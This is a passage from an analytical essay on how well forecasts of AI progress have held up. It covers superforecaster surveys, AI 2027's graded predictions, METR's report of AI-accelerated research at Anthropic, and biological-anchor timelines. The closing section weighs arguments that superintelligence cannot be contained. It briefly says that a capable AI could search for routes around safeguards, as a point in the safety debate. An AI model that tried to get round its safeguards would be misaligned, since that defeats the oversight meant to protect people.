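| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
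| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The four results in the table are not independent, because faster progress in language models raises all four scores at once. The superforecasters' estimates imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 for the whole set if the results were independent, and 2.3% at the other extreme, if all four always occurred together. The table is therefore strong evidence that the superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress, but their error is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

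The mistake was also about timing. Someone who was sure that an AI would win gold by 2040 could still have given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by 2025, so these answers did not imply that the goal was impossible.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So these forecasters were not too cautious about every technology. Their mistakes fit the pattern in the older collections, where forecasts of progress came true more often for computing than for machinery.

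Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The institute explains that the no-change rule succeeded because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur. Its success therefore may not vindicate people who say that nothing will happen.

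The Brier score, a common rule for scoring forecasts, barely penalises someone who rules out every breakthrough when breakthroughs are rare. It is the average of (p − o)² across all forecasts, where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 possible breakthroughs and three of them happen. A forecaster who gives each breakthrough a 0% chance scores 0.0300, and one who gives each the correct 3% scores 0.0291. The scores are almost identical, although the first forecaster allowed no chance of an unforeseen substitute. A good Brier score over many questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster handles small chances of a breakthrough well.

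EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

### Short-range forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey of a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the institute asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. When researchers introduced the test earlier that year, no model could solve any of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert expected the best score on that section to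 be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the level expected for 2030 about five years early. The score came from problems set in the third quarter of 2025. The institute notes that models may do worse on later sets, though the forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or higher.

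According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the size of the error is uncertain.

People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress have done better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about the year ahead. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

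| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
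| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Of the benchmark forecasts, the one for Cybench was furthest off. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend and argued instead that the tasks were very hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

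Extending the revenue trend produced forecasts that were too low. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year. They also started from an outdated figure, as the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true total gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually expect from AI enthusiasts.

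The median forecast was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may be part of the reason. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole test, so a system that solved every task correctly might have scored only about 84%.

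### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each measure has moved with the pace in the scenario, and estimates that overall progress has been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

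At that pace, an event predicted for 21 months after publication would happen about 32 months after it. The scenario's takeoff, predicted to span 2027, would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors expected it somewhat later than that, because they thought growth in computing power and the number of researchers would slow.

The 65% figure is an average by category, which the authors preferred so that computing power would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%, though the faulty checks may explain part of that gap too. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

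In August 2026 the project repeated the exercise in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the pace at 70 to 90%, using about 75% as its working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the authors had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Their largest error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey they chose. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that.

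Progress was a quarter to a third slower than AI 2027 predicted, a modest error for such a specific forecast and much smaller than Kahn and Wiener's. But the events that made the scenario famous were predicted for later dates, and it could be nearly right about revenue and benchmark scores but wrong about superintelligence.

Such grades can also go out of date quickly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses a 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted general AI by 2027. It rates AI revenue well below his rough projection of about $100 billion a year, using spring 2026 figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. That August, Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

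Dates on the forecasting site Metaculus have also slipped. Its users once expected "weakly general AI" in 2027, but by late July 2026 the date stood at August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, so the date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass. The forecasters now consider the earlier estimate too early, but nobody can score either date until a system passes or 2028 ends.

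### A trend that may have bent upwards

On 5 November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

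If this is right, simple extrapolation was too low, and so were the forecasts of several people known for expecting fast progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one observed about a 4% chance. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland now think, based on METR's figures, that AI's speed-up of AI research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule. Three months earlier, they had estimated that events overall were moving at about three-quarters of the scenario's speed.

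The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts rely on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside the companies. He calculates that their models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The AI 2027 scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100, and the gap has been growing.

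Some gap was to be expected. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the software might be up to ten times faster. AI 2027 had also acknowledged that real work could differ from benchmarks. But a factor of ten does not account for a gap of 33 or more. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark automatically, whereas real research is full of unclear instructions and broken tools.

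The company figures could understate progress, because if researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length could stay flat. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, although METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The companies could help settle the argument by testing every new model on a fixed sample of real research tasks.

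## What the pattern implies for transformative AI

Most AI forecasts scored so far covered only a few years. Arguments about transformative AI cover a much longer period, so nobody can yet check them against the outcome. But we can examine them as we examined Bickerton's case against a Moon shot, by asking which method each one depends on and whether other methods would face the same obstacle.

### Ten factors and their product

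*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, puts the chance at 0.4%. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest and used the contest's demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

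| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
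| Problems caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The essay is persuasive because none of these numbers looks extreme. The ten factors would have to average about 79% for their product to reach 10%, and about 93% for it to reach 50%. Anyone who expects AGI of this kind by 2043 has to defend probabilities that high or explain which steps are unnecessary.

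Suppose the estimate omits a second way to get the cost below $25 an hour, independent of the first and equally likely to work. Including it raises that factor from 16% to 29% (1 − 0.84²) and the product to 0.74%, still below 1%. If each of the five technical steps had a second route like this, the product would be 3.6%, about nine times the original estimate.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that the steps in its forecast can compensate for one another. If the algorithms turn out much better than expected, companies need fewer chips, and a clever enough AI can manage with worse robots. He compared the method to adding five uncertain quantities, where the total has an even chance of being above average but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32.

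Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not treated the steps as independent, since each probability assumes success at the earlier steps. The commenter answered that this does not help, and the full formula shows why:

P(AGI) = P(all steps succeed) × P(AGI | all succeed) + P(some step fails) × P(AGI | some step fails).

The essay calculates only the first term. If AGI still arrived in 5% of the cases where some step fails, the second term would add about five percentage points, for a total of 5.4%. The essay's conclusion therefore holds only if every step is very nearly necessary.

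For some steps this is a reasonable requirement. The 70% for wars is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, so failing that step means missing the deadline by definition. Robots are also close to necessary if AI has to do nearly all human work, including plumbing. Sanders argued that today's robot bodies are not good enough, because hardly anyone hires people to operate robots remotely, even though many would happily do it for a dollar an hour.

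The second step is harder to defend as a requirement. People learn most physical skills within ten years, and a company could train one machine at that pace and then copy it. Sanders agreed that slow learning would not matter if AGI existed today, but he pointed out that AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn everything before the deadline.

The commenter did not offer a competing number, because he found the steps too loosely defined to assign probabilities to them. The opposite error, inflating a total probability by listing many routes, is often harder to spot. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people rarely add up the probabilities openly. More often they say there are many ways for something to happen and let the listener assume it is likely.

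Much of the disagreement disappears under a less demanding definition of transformative AI. Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for AI that was as smart as people, or that more than doubled the world's economic output, and he expected AI to change human life and work wildly over the coming decades. An effect on the scale of the industrial revolution does not require a robot plumber at $25 an hour. People who quote the 0.4% as an estimate for transformative AI in this sense are misusing it.

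### Estimates based on the human brain

The essay's lowest factor, the cost of running AGI, rests partly on a comparison with the brain. The best-known attempt to use such a comparison to forecast when transformative AI will arrive is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. She used six possible answers and gave each a weight. The table, drawn from a summary by Epoch AI, gives computation in arithmetic operations.

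| Assumption about the computing needed for training | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that waits between 17 minutes and 12 days for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
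| A brain-sized network that waits between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| As much as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | | 10% |

The long waits increase the computation needed because a network that learns only at the end of a task has to process the whole task to learn from it once. Cotra then estimated when a company could afford each amount of computation, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

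Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come mainly from more computing and with predicting the growth in spending fairly well. Her largest error was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the figure at 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of how much less computing researchers needed over time to match a 2012 image classifier. Most of the easy improvements on that task had already been made by the time of the study, and she lowered its figure further to be cautious. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

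The forecast implied that the combined gains from more computing and better algorithms would multiply by about 3.6 a year, but the actual figure was about 10.7. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The middle of Cotra's most heavily weighted assumption is 3 × 10³⁴. Getting there from GPT-3 takes 21 years at the forecast rate and 11 at the actual rate, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Cotra's full model gives later dates because it lets growth slow down and includes assumptions that require more computing. John Crox, a critic, put the newer growth figures into a successor of her model and got 2030.

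Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's original date of 2052 is no longer plausible. That may be right, but so far only newer forecasts contradict the date. The same growth figures imply that companies passed the lowest amount of computing in the table, one brain's learning up to age 32, in about 2025, and transformative AI did not arrive that year. Cotra had given only a 5% probability to the assumption that this amount would be enough, so the result counts little against her forecast, but it does show that matching the brain's computing is not enough by itself.

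Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects forecasting AGI by comparing computers with the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more sensible only because we know less about how brains compute. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of things one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take the brain a great deal of computation may take a chip very little.

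In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. The computers arrived in time, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. This was a precedent for Yudkowsky's argument that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing it needs at each level of human knowledge, which can't be derived from biology. AGI could need more or less computing than the brain does.

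Cotra's approach is less exposed to this objection than Moravec's. She did not claim that transformative AI required training one enormous network with 2020 algorithms, and she thought her model probably underestimated the chances at later dates because people would have found other methods by then. Assuming a particular method is less of a problem in this kind of argument than in a forecast of impossibility. If one method would work by 2052, other methods can only bring the date forward, whereas showing that one method fails doesn't rule out the others. But the argument still depends on the first method working, and nobody has shown that a large enough network would be transformative.

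Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, either because existing methods would work faster than she thought or because someone would invent better ones. Astral Codex Ten judges that he has been right about the speed so far, but because existing methods have worked faster than Cotra thought, with no change of method on the scale he seemed to expect.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo disputes the common argument that transformative AI must be far away because AI lacks some property of the brain, such as learning from few examples. He replies that a critic in the 1890s could have made the same argument against aeroplanes. Nobody then understood how buzzards soared without flapping or how birds kept their balance, and aeroplanes still use far more energy than birds. Evolution produces intricate and efficient designs even when a crude one would do, because a bigger brain needs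 more food and makes birth more dangerous. The brain would therefore look just as intricate even if a simple network ten times its size could match it.

Kokotajlo also plotted the power of historical engines against their weight and found that powered flight came at about the time when engines matched bird muscle. He infers that ingenuity determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. The 1890s machines fit this fairly well, since Ader already had a light engine and mainly lacked the control that the Wrights supplied six years later. But for AI, a delay of six years or a decade would matter a great deal. Kokotajlo calls the comparison weak evidence and would like a wider study of inventions with a counterpart in nature. Flight, as he says, illustrates his point nicely. Controlled fusion would have given a very different impression, because the stars show that fusion is possible,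 yet there is still no fusion power station after more than seventy years of work.

Kokotajlo does say that a good objection would have to show that AI needs the missing property and that researchers will not soon find out how to supply it. His example is the ability to learn from little data. An AI that needs millions of attempts can learn to answer customers' calls, but nobody can run a company or design a chip a million times for practice. If larger networks are too slow to improve at learning from little data, and decades of research have not found another way, transformative AI could be a long way off. Kokotajlo thinks this argument has the right form but doubts some of its premises. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about flight control.

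The human brain shows that no law of physics prevents a 20-watt object from having human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, therefore have to argue that computers in particular cannot reproduce what brains do. But the brain's existence does not show when human-level AI could be built, what it would cost or how to design it, and it is not evidence about intelligence far above the human level.

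### Where the experts stood in late 2026

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the most prominent sceptic about current methods. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from video and other sensory data rather than text, and he has founded a company to build such machines. His objection is to the method, and he doesn't say that human-level AI is impossible. If he is right, a great deal of money is going into the wrong method, and the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how soon his alternative or somebody else's works.

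One of his earlier arguments shows how such a claim can fail. In talks in 2023 he reasoned that if a language model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks quickly. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, it is about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct if a single mistake ruins the answer. But models that reason at length can notice a mistake and go back, much as error correction rescued quantum computers from a similar calculation. LeCun's argument about the physical world does not depend on this formula and is harder to test. A system that learned to handle unfamiliar machinery mainly from text would count against it, and so far none has.

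The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts is more cautious about AGI dates than most people in the industry. The panel's definition of AGI is a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Treating the experts' 2050 date as a 50% chance gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then, although medians don't combine exactly. Members of such panels have tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, but a high benchmark score is much easier to achieve than outperforming professionals in every such occupation.

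The companies expect faster progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* forecast very small discoveries by AI in 2026 and, with some confidence, more significant ones from 2028, though it adds that the company "could of course be wrong". OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Jack Clark, one of its founders, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

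Both companies sell AI and raise money from investors who hope for rapid progress, so we should discount their forecasts somewhat. But they also see models and internal results that outsiders do not, and LeCun has a company to promote too. Checking what each forecast refers to is more useful than weighing these incentives. An AI could build its successor in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect for years afterwards, so Clark and the median expert could both be right.

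They could not both be right if AI research by AI soon led to very rapid progress in everything else. Sanders and his critic had already agreed in 2023 that their main disagreement was about whether this would happen. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of help from AI. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement k times as large. As in Szilard's chain reaction, the total improvement is 1/(1 − k) times the original as long as k is below 1. With a k of 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of every human advance and then dies out, whereas progress sustains itself if k reaches 1.

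Physicists can measure a reactor's k, but nobody has measured k well for AI research, where it probably changes as models improve and easy discoveries run out. The finding that k is too low today is therefore a poor guide to its value in 2030. Identifying a part of research that AI cannot speed up would make a stronger argument.

### Which obstacles would stop every method?

People who doubt that AI will keep advancing usually mention electricity, chips, data or the slowness of physical experiments. *Technology Forecasting* includes questions about hard constraints and bottlenecks that help to sort these obstacles. A quick first test is whether the human brain faces the same obstacle. If it doesn't, the obstacle is not a universal limit on human-level intelligence.

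Electricity fails this test as a universal limit, since the brain needs only 20 watts. But every leading company currently relies on training ever larger models, so power is a bottleneck they all share. If the power drawn by the largest AI site, about one gigawatt in 2026, doubled every year, it would exceed 500 gigawatts after nine years. That is roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States, so the growth has to slow well before then.

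Slower growth in computing would not stop progress, because algorithms improve too. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Crox reports, a factor of about 3.6 comes from more computing and a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms. If the amount of computing stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the progress that now takes one year would take a little over two. But algorithms might not keep that pace, because researchers discover better ones by running experiments on a lot of computers. If researchers need more computing each year to keep finding better algorithms, both sources of progress will slow together.

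Computing has a universal energy limit, but current hardware is far from it. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the machine is made of. Per operation, leading AI chips use about ten million times the minimum needed to erase the 16 bits of a typical number. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times its own thermodynamic minimum.

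Chips are a tighter shared bottleneck than power, because there are fewer ways to get them. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the advanced ones, and they all depend on ASML's lithography machines. A war or an earthquake there could hold back LeCun's approach as much as OpenAI's. That is a strong reason to expect delays, but it gives little reason to expect permanent failure, since governments and companies can build factories elsewhere in five or ten years.

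The shortage of data is mostly a limit of one method, training on human writing. Leading language models train on more than ten trillion tokens, and the supply of good writing is limited. A person reaches adulthood after hearing and reading perhaps a few hundred million words, so intelligence does not require that much text. Companies have already found a partial substitute in training models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. This produces new training material without new human writing, but it works less well where checking is slow or a matter of judgement, as in running a company.

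Physical experiments are different, because human scientists have to wait for them too. Sanders pointed out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that a program can play itself at Go millions of times overnight, because a computer can simulate the game exactly and determine who won. Makers of self-driving cars have had to drive real cars millions of miles, because their simulations are imperfect and someone has to judge what counts as a mistake. He also found it hard to imagine how an AI would become the world's best swimming teacher by practising on thousands of children at once.

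Sanders was answering his critic's argument that companies can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once, and that even an inefficient use of them should cut the waiting time tenfold. The argument is plausible for driving, where many short trips can replace a long one, but it doesn't work when each trial takes years. Ten thousand extra researchers cannot find out in one year whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. The formula for processor cores also applies here. If thinking takes 70% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes 30%, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast makes the whole project only 3.3 times as fast.

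Slow experiments are therefore the obstacle most likely to constrain every method, at least for some goals. Even they have substitutes. Doctors can measure cholesterol after a few months instead of counting heart attacks after five years, and a good enough theory can make some experiments unnecessary. Slow experiments also hardly restrict software research, which is where the companies expect AI to accelerate first. They are a better reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine within two years than within thirty.

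### Claims that AI can never be safe

People on both sides of the debate about whether advanced AI is dangerous also use impossibility arguments. *Technology Forecasting* describes the argument that AI can never be much more capable than we are, and so can't be dangerous, because the time needed to solve many important problems grows explosively with their size, for machines as well as people. But the proofs that these problems are hard concern exact answers to the worst cases. An AI that finds good answers to ordinary cases a little sooner than its rivals could still gain a great advantage over them.

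Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues use the same kind of mathematics to argue the other side in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They consider a checker that can determine whether running any given program would ever harm people. For any harmless program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes. To judge the new program, the checker would have to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so such a checker cannot exist.

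The theorem is correct, but it assumes that we must judge every possible program. We could instead refuse to run any program that we can't prove safe, though this would rule out many harmless ones. Engineers have done this on a small scale. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification says. Nobody knows how to do anything similar for a large neural network, or how to write a specification of "harm". Avoiding the theorem this way is therefore possible in principle but not with present methods, which is a much weaker claim than that AI can never be safe.

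The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a different argument. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared controlling superintelligent AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. He reasons that such a system would have to work forever without a single catastrophic mistake. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37%, and over a long enough period catastrophe is practically certain.

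But no law of nature keeps the risk constant in the way that conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82%. An 18% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling, but the example shows that Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on how fast the risk can fall, which he leaves out of his comparison.

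His pessimism has a better basis in a difference between safety and invention. An inventor can fail a hundred times and needs only one success. *Technology Forecasting* compares inventors to hackers, who need to find only one way past a company's defences. People trying to keep AI safe are in the company's position, because they have to block every serious route to disaster, including those nobody has listed, and a capable AI or a malicious user can look for substitutes just as engineers do. The history of engineering substitutes therefore gives equally good reason to doubt that no safety method will ever work and that any particular safeguard is impossible to get round. A safety method also has to work before the systems that need it are running, whereas radio engineers lost little by waiting more than twenty years for proof of the ionosphere.
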